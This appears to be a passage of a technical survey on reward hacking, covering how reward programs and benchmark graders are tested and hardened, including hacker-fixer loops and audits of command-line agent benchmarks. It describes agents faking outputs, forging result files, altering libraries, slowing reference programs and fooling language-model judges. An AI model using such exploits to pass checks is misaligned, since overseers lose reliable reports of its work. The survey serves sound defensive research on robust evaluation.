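If hacking were as common under SafeStan as without a gate, a sample of 218 programs would contain two or three hacks on average and none about 8% of the time. The result for the judge is harder to attribute to chance, but the runs may have differed in other ways, such as length. In the conference abstract, Karwowski and colleagues write that SafeStan "suppresses" likelihood hacking during training. In the revised abstract, they say only that the checkers rejected every exploit family found, which is closer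 to what the experiments support.

### Honest models outside the fragment

To estimate how much the rules exclude, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 Stan models from textbooks, tutorials and other public sources. A language model tried to rewrite each one for SafeStan, and the researchers ran the successful rewrites and the originals to confirm that their results matched. Of the 1,163 models, 62% needed either no change (315) or only mechanical edits (406).

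The most common obstacle, in 164 of the remaining models, was a flat prior. This treats every value of an unknown quantity as equally plausible, all the way to infinity, so its probabilities cannot add up to 1. A flat prior can be reasonable when the only goal is to estimate the quantity, but it leaves the likelihood of the data undefined, which makes a reward based on that likelihood meaningless. Replacing it with a very wide but proper distribution solves the problem. Another 40 models used mixtures, which the safe fragment permits but Stan has no built-in operation for. The researchers project that 79.5% of the models would fit within the safe fragment if both obstacles were removed.

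The rest include many legitimate models, such as hidden Markov models, estimates of animal populations from repeated captures, and survival analyses with incomplete data. In a medical study, for example, some patients are still alive when the study ends. For each of them, the program has to add the log probability that the patient survives beyond that date, and Stan users often write this with the scoring operation. SafeStan could include a trusted, built-in version of each calculation, but somebody would have to write and verify it first.

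### The need for an exact definition

Unlike most exploits, likelihood hacking can be defined exactly without referring to the right answer. Nobody needs to know a coin's true bias to see that assigning a probability of 1 to both heads and tails is wrong. The proof depends on this definition, since it shows that every permitted operation preserves one equation. The researchers also used the equation to test programs numerically and find exploits without relying on a person's opinion of the code.

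Potential-based shaping has an equation too, but it only protects the best policy for a task score that somebody has already chosen. Most reward programs have to express the goal itself, and no similar equation is available for them. In the key task, the same line of code for the pick-up bonus can help the agent or lead to the drop-and-retrieve cycle, depending on the environment and the policy.

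For a coding agent, the designers want to give a reward only when the agent has fixed the bug, but no general formula defines a real fix. A restricted language could forbid graders from reading any file that the agent can write. That would rule out the grader that relies on `results.json`, but also every grader that examines the agent's code.

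## Tests on behaviour already known to be good or bad

Developers can test a candidate reward program before training a policy on it by using it to score behaviour they already know to be good or bad. They can usually identify a real bug fix, for example, even though no formula defines one, and they may have one recording of a robot opening a door and dozens of it failing. If the failures score higher than the successes, the program isn't worth a training run. The test needs reliably labelled examples, and its results apply only to behaviour that resembles them.

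### Ranking recorded trajectories

CARD, a 2024 system by Sun and colleagues for writing and revising rewards, tests revised reward programs on stored trajectories, which are records of the states and actions in one episode. It stores 100 trajectories after each training run, and the environment marks each one as a success or a failure. When the language model revises the reward program, the new version scores each stored trajectory by its discounted return divided by its number of steps. The strict form of the rule requires every success to score higher than every failure. In practice, CARD accepts a program if the success scores higher in at least about 80% of the comparisons. Otherwise it skips training and sends the language model the percentage, along with details of two trajectories.

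The key program from earlier illustrates the rule. It gives 0.5 for every pick-up, on top of a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

| Recorded behaviour | Outcome | Return | Steps | Return per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key and reaches the goal at step 20 | Success | 1.29 | 21 | 0.061 |
| Wanders and never finds the key | Failure | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Takes the key but never opens the door | Failure | 0.47 | 100 | 0.005 |
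| Picks up and drops the key until time runs out | Failure | 14.46 | 100 | 0.145 |

If the recordings contain only the first three kinds of behaviour, the program passes. It fails the strict rule only if somebody has recorded the drop-and-retrieve cycle, and even then it can pass the 80% threshold. Pairing each of 50 successes with each of 50 failures gives 2,500 pairs. If one of the failures is a recording of the cycle, the program ranks 50 pairs wrongly and is still 98% accurate.

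Dividing the return by the number of steps hides another kind of exploit. Sun and colleagues divide because an episode usually ends when the agent succeeds, so a long failure can collect more reward than a short success. But a learner that maximises the return may then prefer the long failure. Under the program that rewarded every forward move, walking in circles for 400 steps earns less than 0.004 per step, while reaching the goal at step 20 earns roughly 0.04 to 0.06 per step. CARD's rule scores reaching the goal far higher, although circling has the higher return. Developers should therefore also compare total returns, using the learner's discount factor and time limit.

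In one of CARD's tasks, a robot arm had to unlock a door. The first revision of the reward program added a bonus based on one number from the lock's orientation, and a comment in the code marked this line as a placeholder. The revision did not improve the policy. After receiving feedback that successes should score higher than failures, the language model removed the bonus and added a reward of 10 for completing the task, and the success rate rose considerably. Performance fell on all three tasks where Sun and colleagues left out this feedback.

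The test's savings are harder to measure. Rescoring stored trajectories takes much less computation than a training run, which took between half an hour and about four hours on one graphics card. But the first program has to be used in training untested, because no trajectories have been recorded yet. The main experiments allowed two revisions, and the second was the final answer, so the test could save at most one run per search. CARD also used about 14,000 tokens of language-model input and output per task, against 663,000 for Eureka, but mainly because it requested 3 programs instead of 96, not because of the ranking test.

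### Scoring reward code against demonstrations

CARD needs the environment to provide a record of which episodes succeeded. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from expert demonstrations, without a task description or a task score. A language model writes reward programs that should give high values to states from the demonstrations and low values to states from other recordings. The search keeps the programs that best separate the two groups. The system then gives the language model the states that a program misjudged, along with the rewards the program assigned, and prompts it for a better version.

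The measure of separation, called fitness, is

average of log D(s) over good states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over bad states

where

D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s))

Here r(s) is the program's reward for state s, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy assigns to the action taken there. D(s) is close to 1 when the reward is high and close to 0 when it is low. Suppose π(a|s) is 0.25 and there is one good state and one bad state. A program that gives a reward of 2 to the good state and −4 to the bad one has a fitness of about −0.10. Swapping the two rewards lowers its fitness to about −6.10.

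Sapora and colleagues tested the method on 20 tasks in BabyAI, a set of grid puzzles much like the key task. They report accuracy on recordings the search had not used, where 1.0 means every good state received a higher reward than every bad state. With eight bad recordings per task, accuracy was 0.59 with one demonstration, 0.70 with two, 0.81 with four and 1.00 with eight. The number of bad recordings mattered less, as accuracy was still 0.95 with eight demonstrations and one bad recording.

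Perfect accuracy did not always lead to a good policy. On the OpenMatchingDoor puzzle, policies trained on GRACE's program succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for policies trained on the true reward. On most of the other puzzles in the comparison, the two success rates were within a few percentage points of each other.

The choice of recordings may explain some of this gap. In BabyAI, the good states were only the final states of the demonstrations, and the bad recordings came from an agent with random initial settings. The test therefore measured whether a program could tell a solved puzzle from aimless wandering. A policy in training also reaches many states in between, where the program's reward and the true reward may differ. On another puzzle, an early program correctly identified success but left the agent stuck partway. The researchers fixed this by showing the language model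 the rewards along a whole demonstration and asking for values that rose steadily.

Their test on phone apps used even easier comparisons. The demonstrations showed people setting a timer or using the stopwatch in a clock app, and the bad recordings came from other apps, such as the calculator and the calendar. A program could separate these by checking only whether the clock app was open. The language model may remove irrelevant states from the demonstrations, which could make the test less trivial, but an accuracy of 1.0 is still weak evidence that a program recognises a running timer. A recording of somebody setting the wrong time in the clock app would be a much more useful bad example.

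### Agreement among programs

Where no recordings exist, developers can compare the candidate programs with each other. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, ask a language model for several reward programs and break each one into components, such as a reward for approaching the target. The fewer programs a component appears in, the higher its uncertainty score. To match components, the system compares their wording and meaning and requires a similarity of at least 0.95.

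The system drops programs whose components duplicate those of another candidate. It then tunes the weights of the remaining components through training runs, with more runs for the more uncertain programs. Over three sets of simulated robot tasks, it needed 52.4% as many training runs as Eureka, ranging from 33% on one set to 72% on another. These figures are for the whole system, which also has a better method for choosing weights. Removing the uncertainty screen increased the number of runs needed for similar performance, so the screen accounts for part of the saving.

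Agreement is useful for finding duplicates but is weak evidence that a reward is right. If every candidate for the key task gives a bonus for each pick-up, they all agree and can all be exploited in the same way. Disagreement is also a poor reason to reject a program. Yang and colleagues found that the most uncertain components were often ones that human designers had not used. In a simulated robot hand task, removing one such component, a penalty on angular velocity, made the trained policy worse. Their system sensibly gives unusual programs more attention, but it still relies on training to find out which are good.

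### How much worse a crash should be

A reward program can rank every example correctly and still encourage bad decisions, because agents often have to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) address this problem in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, which proposes eight sanity checks for reward functions and finds flaws in nearly all the published driving rewards it examines. Two of the checks use trajectories that a developer can write down without a simulator.

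A driving reward might give 1 point for every 100 metres driven and subtract 10 for a crash, with no discounting. On a 10-kilometre trip, a car that arrives safely earns 100, and a car that stays parked earns 0. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 10 = 40, which is more than the parked car earns. Most people would consider the crash worse, so this one comparison is enough to expose the fault.

Raising the penalty to 100 fixes the ranking, since the crash is now worth −50. The next check asks how likely a crash would have to be before the reward favoured leaving the car parked. If the probability of a crash is q, driving has an expected reward of

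100(1 − q) − 50q

This equals zero when q is 2/3. Driving therefore scores higher on average than staying parked even when three trips in five end in a crash. Moving the break-even point to one crash in 100,000 trips would require a penalty of about 10 million. A penalty that large may disrupt the learning algorithm, and clipping the output would undo the increase. But designers can at least use the calculation to see what risk they are accepting, which they can't learn from a correct ranking of the three trips.

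### Reference solutions for graders

The obvious example of good behaviour for testing a grader is a finished solution to the task. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to screen tasks for command-line agents. A language model rewrites an existing task's instructions, data, reference solution and tests together, along with the container in which everything runs. The system then checks the files for obvious faults, builds the container and runs the reference solution. It accepts the task only if the tests then give a reward of 1.

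The acceptance test rejects a task if its container does not build, its tests look for the wrong file or the reference solution does not meet its requirements. Envs-FORGE made 291 attempts to produce 100 accepted tasks. Training on those tasks raised a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate on one benchmark from 40.0% to 49.2%. However, the methods that Envs-FORGE outperformed used the same acceptance test, so the comparison does not measure how much the test contributed.

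Because one model writes both the solution and the tests, they can contain the same mistake. For example, if the instructions are to list orders newest first, but the solution and tests both put the oldest first, the task passes the check even though an agent that follows the instructions gets a reward of zero. Wu and colleagues therefore describe a reward of 1 for the reference solution as evidence of internal consistency.

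The larger gap is that this grader would also pass:

```python
def grade(workspace):
    return 1.0
```

The acceptance rule in Envs-FORGE requires the reference solution to get a reward of 1, but a test that gives every solution a reward of 1 would also meet this requirement. The prompt tells the language model to write tests that return 0 on failure, but Wu and colleagues describe no run on an empty or wrong solution to confirm that the tests do this.

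### Empty and altered solutions

The missing test is easy to add. It starts the container, runs the grader without changing anything, and requires a reward of 0. This catches the grader above, as well as tasks whose starting files already contain the answer.

A grader that always returns 1 is fairly harmless in training with GRPO, which Wu and colleagues also use. No attempt scores above the average, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce and the task only wastes computing time. A grader that rewards some wrong answers and not others does more damage, because the agent can learn to produce the wrong answers it rewards.

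To find such graders, developers need wrong answers that look almost right, which they can make by adding errors to the reference solution. They should also change the solution in ways that keep it correct, since a grader may reject correct work that differs from the reference. Suppose the agent has to sort a list of orders by date and save it as `sorted.csv`. The table gives the reward from four possible graders.

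| Grader | Reference solution | No file submitted | Two rows swapped | Extra blank line at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Checks that the file exists | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Compares every character with the reference | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads the rows and compares them in order | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the instructions don't mention blank lines, only the last grader is right in every column. All four pass the reference test, but the first fails the empty test, the second fails the test with swapped rows, and the third fails the test with a blank line.

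The grader that reads `results.json` would pass all these tests. The test software writes an accurate file for the reference solution, an untouched project and a damaged solution, so the grader scores each one correctly. None of these cases involves an agent that forges the file, which has to be tested by deliberately attacking the grader.

### Tasks that nobody can complete

Generated tasks often fail the reference test. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had language models generate 500 websites for training agents on tasks such as shopping and booking. Only 48.6% of the tasks on the unrepaired sites were feasible.

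The sites averaged 12.4 defects each. Most were content errors, such as invalid values in a form, or structural errors, such as broken links. Missing controls and missing workflow steps were less common but the most likely to make a task impossible, so a count of defects would be a poor guide to which sites were usable.

Fixed rules can find many of the structural errors. In this system, they check that every page is reachable, links work, database records have the right format and each button changes only the fields it should. A booking site can pass all these checks and still have no step for confirming the booking. Zhang and colleagues therefore add separate reviews of the content, the consistency between pages and the feasibility of each task. The system repairs the defects it accepts, then repeats the process. It aims to stop only when no critical defect remains and every task has a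 sequence of actions that satisfies its completion test.

After verification and repair, 94.8% of tasks were feasible. The rest were still impossible, so any task on which every attempt fails is worth checking closely. Like a reference solution, a working sequence of actions shows that an agent can earn the reward honestly, but it doesn't rule out earning it by cheating.

### Measuring a grader against human labels

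The most thorough of these tests compare a grader's verdicts with those of people. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a benchmark set in a simulated smartphone with apps for email, messages, calendars and shopping. Each task has a reference list of the actions that change something, such as sending an email. The verifier ignores actions that change nothing, so the agent can read and search freely.

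The verifier first checks that the agent used each tool the right number of times. It then tries to match every reference action with one of the agent's actions. Details such as the identity of an email must match exactly, while a language model judges whether two pieces of text are equivalent. Actions that depend on each other must come in the right order. If the task sets a time for an action, the agent may act up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. The agent passes only if every reference action has a match.

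People labelled 450 recorded trajectories as correct or incorrect, and Froger and colleagues compared the verifier with a language model that judged each trajectory without these rules.

| | Agreement with people | Share of passes that were correct | Share of correct work that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Gaia2's verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Nearly half of the trajectories that the language model passed were wrong. Used as a training reward, the model would have reinforced failures almost as often as successes. The verifier mostly made the opposite error, rejecting about 5% of correct work. Some of its strictness is by design. It fails an agent that sends a message through a different app from the one in the reference, even if the message arrives. It also fails an agent that puts an event in the wrong place in the calendar and then corrects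 it, because the agent has used more actions than the reference.

Froger and colleagues also tested the verifier on altered copies of the reference actions. Some changes should not have affected the verdict, which, judging by the verifier's rules, might include swapping two independent actions. Others, such as replying to the wrong email, should have led the verifier to reject the copy.

Even so, an exploit appeared when they used an early version for reinforcement learning. The agent learned to fill free-text fields with convoluted content that the language-model judge accepted, and the exact rules did not apply to those fields. They fixed this by adding a check on whether the text was sensible in context. Ordinary agents had no reason to write such convoluted text, so recordings of their behaviour were unlikely to include any.

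### How often recorded tests miss a rare exploit

Suppose 1 trajectory in 1,000 contains a certain exploit, and developers test a reward program on 200 trajectories chosen at random. The probability that none of them contains it is

0.999^200 ≈ 0.82

The test therefore misses the exploit 82% of the time. A set of 450 trajectories, as large as Gaia2's labelled set, would miss it 64% of the time. The developers would need about 3,000 trajectories for a 95% chance of including at least one example, and somebody would have to label them all. Even if 200 trajectories contain no exploit, its true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

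A fault that affects 1 trajectory in 1,000 would be tolerable if training did not increase that rate. Suppose each update doubles the odds of the exploit because it earns more reward than the agent's other behaviour. Its share rises from 0.1% to about 51% after 10 updates and 94% after 14. Real training is less regular, and exploits were still rare at the end of the likelihood-hacking runs described earlier. But training also produces far more behaviour than a test set contains. The model wrote 800 programs at each step of those runs, so an exploit that occurs in 1 program in 1,000 would have a 55% chance of appearing in the first step and a 98% chance of appearing within five.

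Adding recordings from trained policies makes the test set more like the behaviour that training produces. CARD does this after each training run. On simulated walking and running tasks, GRACE adds the learner's trajectories to the bad examples ten times during the search. Treating all of them as bad works while the learner is poor, but once it matches the expert, its good behaviour will be labelled bad. Both systems also have to train a policy before they can add its exploits to the test set.

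Developers can add an exploit they have already thought of to the test without training an agent. A few lines of code can make an agent pick up and drop the key 47 times, which a random agent would almost never do in one episode. Under the strict rule, the ranking test then rejects the program. Finding exploits that nobody has thought of requires a deliberate search.

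## Attacking the grader before training

To find exploits nobody has thought of, developers can instruct a language-model agent to get full marks without doing the task, then fix the grader wherever the agent succeeds.

An agent that is trying to cheat the grader looks for rare behaviour, so an exploit that appears in 1 in 1,000 ordinary runs might turn up in its first few attempts. The agent can also learn from failed attempts and start again on a repaired grader, for which nobody has recorded any examples yet.

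Letting the attacker read the grader's code helps it find exploits. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from KernelBench, a benchmark where agents write faster programs for graphics processors. The grader divides the running time of a reference program by that of the agent's program, so an attacker can raise its score by slowing the reference down. None of 49 attempts without access to the code used this exploit, while attackers that could read the code used it twice.

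### An audit of 1,860 tasks

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, report an audit of five benchmarks for command-line agents. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) were told to find a shortcut for the tasks but could not read the graders. They passed the grader in 4,848 runs, and a language-model judge labelled 3,632 of those runs (75%) as cheating. The cheating runs covered 409 tasks, or 22% of the total.

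The number of exploitable tasks is uncertain. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same data, lists 331, and Zhong and colleagues list 323, but both report 3,632 cheating runs. The same runs cannot come from both 323 and 409 different tasks, so the papers must count tasks differently or contain an error. Depending on the count, the attackers beat 17% to 22% of the graders.

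Even 22% may be too low, because these attackers didn't have the graders' code. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, the scanner mentioned earlier that BenchShield outperformed. BenchJack reads a benchmark's code before attacking it. It produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks tested and got near-perfect scores on nine, without solving any tasks.

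In 62% of the cheating runs in the *Terminal Wrench* data, the agent submitted work that passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 29%, it fabricated the expected output, and in 12% it replaced or altered programs or libraries on the system. These categories overlap, and many tasks allowed several exploits, so blocking one often left others open.

Of the 1,860 audited tasks, 1,376 came from SETA, a collection in which a language model writes the reference solutions and graders. The audit used a January version of the collection. For the July release, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, as described in *SETA*. Zhong and colleagues describe the graders in agent benchmarks as typically hand-written.

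Attackers beat 238 (17%) of the SETA graders. Of the 484 tasks from other sources, they beat 85 (18%) by the lowest count and 171 (35%) by the highest. The audit therefore can't establish whether machine-written graders are safer than the others or about equally easy to exploit.

Shen and colleagues require the reference solution to pass every test and an untouched environment to fail every test. If they applied these two checks in January, all 238 exploitable graders passed them.

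### Moving the grader to a separate container

Zeng and colleagues propose a method that begins before any attack. It closes a gap in *Train What You Deploy*, which copies the grader in at the last moment but still runs it where the agent may have altered the tools the grader uses.

Their system instead runs the reference solution in a disposable container, records which files it changes, and uses these changes to list the files that the grader needs. After an agent finishes, the system copies only the listed files into a clean container and runs the grader there. In the `results.json` example, the tests would run in the clean container and write their own results file, so a forged copy would have no effect.

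The first version of the list of files to copy to the grader usually includes the agent's whole working directory, so altered files can still reach the grader. Running the grader in a separate container also doesn't help if it poorly checks the files it is supposed to receive. For example, a grader that checks only whether `sorted.csv` exists will accept an empty file.

### The hacker-fixer loop

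After separation, the system looks for the remaining faults in a hacker-fixer loop, in which one agent attacks the grader and another repairs it. For the command-line tasks, both agents use GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model than those that later test the result. Each round has three stages:

1. The attacker reads the current grader and the list of copied files, then makes up to three attempts to get full marks without doing the task. A language-model judge decides whether a successful attempt was really cheating.
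2. The fixer receives a summary of the attack and some examples of legitimate solutions. It can change the grader, the list of copied files or the environment in which the agent works.
3. The repair must pass three acceptance tests. If it fails one, the fixer receives the reason and can try again a limited number of times.

In the first acceptance test, a language model compares the grader before and after the repair and rejects changes that weaken a real check, hide the tests or alter what counts as completing the task. The second runs the repaired grader on known legitimate solutions, all of which must still pass. In the third, a new agent attempts the task honestly from the original instructions, without seeing the grader or the reference solution.

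The third test can catch mistakes that replay misses. In one task, the agent had to write a command-line program for classifying images. A repair shortened the list of copied files, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. The new agent then wrote a correct program that failed because it used a file no longer on the list. The fixer added that file back and kept the new checks against cheating.

An accepted repair becomes the target of the next attack. The loop runs for up to 15 rounds and can stop earlier if the attacker fails three times in a row.

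### Results on 102 Terminal Bench tasks

Zeng and colleagues tested the repaired graders on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a widely used benchmark of command-line work. They used stronger models as attackers, with three attempts per task in each condition. The attack success rate is how often an agent told to cheat gets full marks without doing the task. Honest success is how often an agent told to do the task properly gets full marks.

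The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

| State of the grader | Honest success | Attack without the grader's code | Attack with published exploits | Attack with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| After separation | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After the loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation accounts for most of the improvement against attackers that could not read the code, but it hardly helped against those that could. The loop helped against both. The other two attackers also did much worse after the loop. GPT-5.6-Sol was at 7.8% without the code and 49.3% with it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was at 8.2% without it and 40.2% with it.

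The original rates are high partly because the researchers chose tasks that Luna could both solve and exploit, so these rates do not represent Terminal Bench as a whole.

The column for published exploits shows that a fixed test set can understate how vulnerable a grader is. Attackers in this condition received descriptions of eight known exploits, all of which tamper with tools the grader uses. After separation, they did worse than attackers without these descriptions, probably because the descriptions pointed them towards tools they could no longer reach. Testing the final graders only this way would give an attack success rate of 5.2%, less than half the rate Opus 5 achieved by looking for its own exploits.

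Letting the weaker attacker read the grader during the loop was important. When the weaker attacker did not have that access, Opus 5 successfully cheated the final graders in 25.8% of attempts when it could not read their code and in 91.2% when it could.

The loop also reduced successful attacks on the machine-written graders. On 155 SETA tasks, Opus 5's attack success rate without the code fell from 90.1% to 62.8% after separation and 35.1% after the loop. With the code, it fell from 98.9% to 74.2% overall. Honest success fell from 95.3% to 90.3%. The final rates are worse than on Terminal Bench, but the researchers selected the two task sets differently, so machine authorship may not be the reason.

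BenchJack provides separate evidence that repeated attack and repair works. Wang, Li and colleagues used it on four benchmarks that had no fatal design flaws and reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

### One repair or many

A cheaper approach is to collect many attacks first and repair the grader once. Zeng and colleagues tried this on the same 102 tasks after separation. They allowed up to 45 attempts per task, stopped after 15 successful attacks and gave the results to the fixer. They ran both the single repair and the full loop with and without the acceptance tests, and again measured the results with Opus 5.

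| Method | Acceptance tests | Honest success | Attack without the code | Attack with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One repair | Yes | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| One repair | No | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Full loop | Yes | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Full loop | No | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

With either method, dropping the acceptance tests made the graders harder to cheat but also made honest agents fail more often. The full loop with the tests did better on all three measures than a single repair without them.

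One reason is that a single repair can introduce faults that go unnoticed because the repaired grader isn't attacked again. In a task about fixing a scientific software library, the single repair added tests but left them dependent on code that the submission could alter. The loop made a similar repair, attacked it and removed the dependency. Opus 5, with access to the code, then beat the grader from the single repair in all three attempts and the grader from the loop in none.

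But the loop cost about six times as much, at an estimated $1.45 per task compared with $0.24. The researchers acknowledge that some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. The gains slowed, too. Opus 5's success rate without the code fell from 30.1% to 18.3% in the first two rounds and to 13.1% by the fifth, but the last ten rounds reduced it by only one more percentage point. With the code, its success rate was still falling at the end.

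### What a failed attack proves

Opus 5 beat 73 of the 102 repaired Terminal Bench graders at least once in three attempts when it could read their code, and 18 when it could not. The graders it never beat may still have exploits, because a cheat that works in one attempt out of five will fail in three independent attempts about half the time.

The loop's stopping rule has the same weakness. On one KernelBench task, the loop stopped after five repairs because the attacker had failed three times in a row. Opus 5 then found another exploit, which moved work to a part of the computer that the timer did not measure. The system labels such a task "robust", which Zeng and colleagues describe as an empirical result and not a guarantee of security.

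For some tasks, no change to the grader would be enough. Zhong and colleagues mention one in which an agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it. From inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. Developers would have to record the agent's actions in some other way, or drop the task.

A low attack success rate is good evidence that a grader is safer than it was, especially against attackers like those in the test, but it does not prove that the grader is safe to train on.

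### Repairs that reject honest work

A grader that rejects every submission has an attack success rate of zero. Zhong and colleagues nearly built such a grader by accident when an earlier version of their loop checked KernelBench repairs only against the reference solution. After the final round, none of the attacks in their test succeeded, but neither did any of the honest attempts. The repairs had blocked a standard way of loading custom code that the reference solution did not use.

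They fixed this by showing the fixer the honest solutions that had failed and asking it to relax the grader. The success rate of honest solutions returned to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Claude Opus 4.7, and the attacks still failed.

On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, the earlier loop included a fresh honest attempt for each repair, but the honest success rate still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the agent had to debug a statistical model. To stop agents from faking a successful fit, a repair compared the program's intermediate calculations with those of a reference, but it also rejected solutions that added a standard penalty to keep the model's coefficients small.

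In training, such a grader would give zero to some correct solutions and steer the agent towards the approach the fixer had in mind. The newer version reduces this problem, mainly by combining overlapping tests. On Terminal Bench, removing any one of the three acceptance tests lowered Opus 5's honest success by at most 3.6 points, while removing all three lowered it by 20. The problem remains on the SETA tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success fell from 92.5% to 84.5% even with all three tests.

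Honest success is also an imperfect measure of false rejection. Zeng and colleagues count every attempt that gets full marks, without checking whether the agent took a shortcut that nobody asked for. If the original grader accepted such shortcuts, some of the later fall in honest success is an improvement. Someone would have to read the rejected work to find out how much.

### Relying on a model to recognise cheating

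The attack success rates depend on a language model's judgment. An attempt counts as an attack only if it gets full marks and GPT-5.6-Sol judges it to be cheating. GPT-5.6-Sol is also one of the three attackers, so it judges its own attempts.

People checked the first 49 tasks in the audit that the judge had marked as exploitable and found no false alarms. This check gives little information about the cheating that the judge missed. Bercovich and colleagues tested another judge, GPT-5.4, on recorded runs. With its threshold set to flag 5% of legitimate runs, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the cheating when it could read the agents' comments on their own work, and 44% when it could see only their actions and the results.

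A judge that misses the same share of cheating before and after repair would understate both cheating rates but still get the relative improvement right. However, the exploits that survive repair may look more like honest work. The judge would then miss a larger share of them, and the repaired graders would appear safer than they are. Missed cheating also weakens the repair loop, because the fixer never receives those attacks.

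*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids the judge by planting known opportunities to cheat, such as a hidden solution, and recording whether an agent uses them. This measures more reliably whether agents cheat when they can, but it detects only the planted exploits, so it can't replace a search for unknown ones.

### Which exploits training is likely to find

An attack success rate comes from agents that were told to cheat. An agent in ordinary training has no such instruction, and it learns an exploit only if it first produces one by chance and gets rewarded for it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these conditions in a measure called exposure:

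exposure = responses per training step × how often the agent produces the exploit × how often the grader accepts it

Suppose an agent writes 256 responses per step and sometimes produces one of two exploits. The first appears in 0.3% of responses and the grader accepts it 90% of the time, which gives about 0.7 rewarded responses per step. The second appears in 1.5% of responses and the grader accepts it 60% of the time, which gives about 2.3. Training will probably reinforce the second exploit first, even though the grader accepts it less often.

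Lyu and colleagues tested this on maths problems, with language models as the graders. Training led to an exploit in 12 of their 36 main runs. The first exploit to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. All 12 runs used hard problems. On these, a successful cheat is often the only response in its group to get a reward, so training reinforces it strongly.

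The agent rarely produced these exploits naturally, so the researchers first taught it to by adding examples to its training data. Their graders were models rather than code. Still, the calculation could help developers decide which repairs to make first. An attack search finds exploits, and sampling the agent before training shows how often it already produces each one.

### No equivalent yet for robots and games

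No one appears to have published a hacker-fixer loop for reward programs that train robots or game-playing agents. *ROOT* (2026) improves robot reward programs by training a policy and having a model describe videos of the policy's behaviour. The policy is trained to earn reward, so any exploits it finds are a by-product, and no separate agent searches for ways to earn the reward while failing the task.

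*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) comes closer. It takes a reward selected by an automatic search and gives the agent a new action, a free reset, that was not available during the search. The agent then learned less well than one trained on the task reward alone. But the researchers chose the exploit in advance, and the test includes no attacker that looks for other exploits and no repair.

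The idea would also apply to the key task. An attacker could look for the behaviour that earns the most shaping reward without ever reaching the goal, and would find the drop-and-retrieve cycle. A fixer could then limit the bonus to the first pick-up and use recorded successes as the replay test. In a small grid, a planning algorithm could do the search exactly. For a robot hand, the attacker would usually have to train a policy to produce the behaviour, so each attack could take as much computation as a trial run.

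## Trial training runs and selection by task score

A learning algorithm searches for whatever earns the most reward, so it can find exploits without a separate attacker. A trial run is a short training run made only to see what behaviour a reward program produces. Developers can make one for each candidate program, score the trained policies on the task itself, and keep the program that produced the highest-scoring policy.

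### Exploits that appear during training

An untrained agent in the key task rarely picks up the key twice, so the pick-up bonus looks harmless in a recording. But training makes actions that lead to reward more likely, so after a few accidental second pick-ups the agent can learn the full drop-and-retrieve cycle, which has a return of about 14.5.

Selection by task score does not count the 14.5 in reward, so it ranks this program below any candidate whose policy reaches the goal. This works even if nobody knows the exploit exists. But if every candidate rewards repeated pick-ups, the selected one will too.

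How the task score treats time also matters. With the shaping weight λ at 0.1, a policy that repeats the cycle and reaches the goal at the last moment has the same success rate as one that goes straight there. Only their discounted task returns differ, at about 0.37 for the cycling policy and 0.82 for the direct one.

### Eight trial runs per kitchen

In Overcooked-AI, Urgun and Gungor screened reward programs with their validity envelope and then selected among them by task score. For each of four kitchen layouts, a language model wrote four programs, and the researchers used each one to train a pair of cooks from scratch for 21 iterations. The model then received feedback on the results, such as how evenly each program divided its shaping reward between the cooks, and wrote four more. Selection depended only on the return from delivered soups.

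The table gives that return for cooks trained on the task reward alone and for the selected program from each generation.

| Layout | Task reward alone | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 ± 39 | 180 ± 25 | 188 ± 10 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 ± 14 | 55 ± 26 | 103 ± 29 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 ± 5 | 102 ± 28 | 153 ± 24 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 ± 38 | 322 ± 36 | 381 ± 25 |

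The largest relative gains came in Forced Coordination, where the cooks have to hand items to each other, and Coordination Ring, where they have to get past each other in a circular corridor.

The number after each ± is the spread over evaluation episodes for one trained pair. It does not measure how much the result would vary if the same program trained another pair. Even if four programs were equally good, the trial run selected as best would beat the average of the four by about one standard deviation of the variation between runs, by luck alone. The paper does not report that variation. A rise from 180 to 188 could easily be chance, but a rise from 13 to 153 is much harder to explain by chance.

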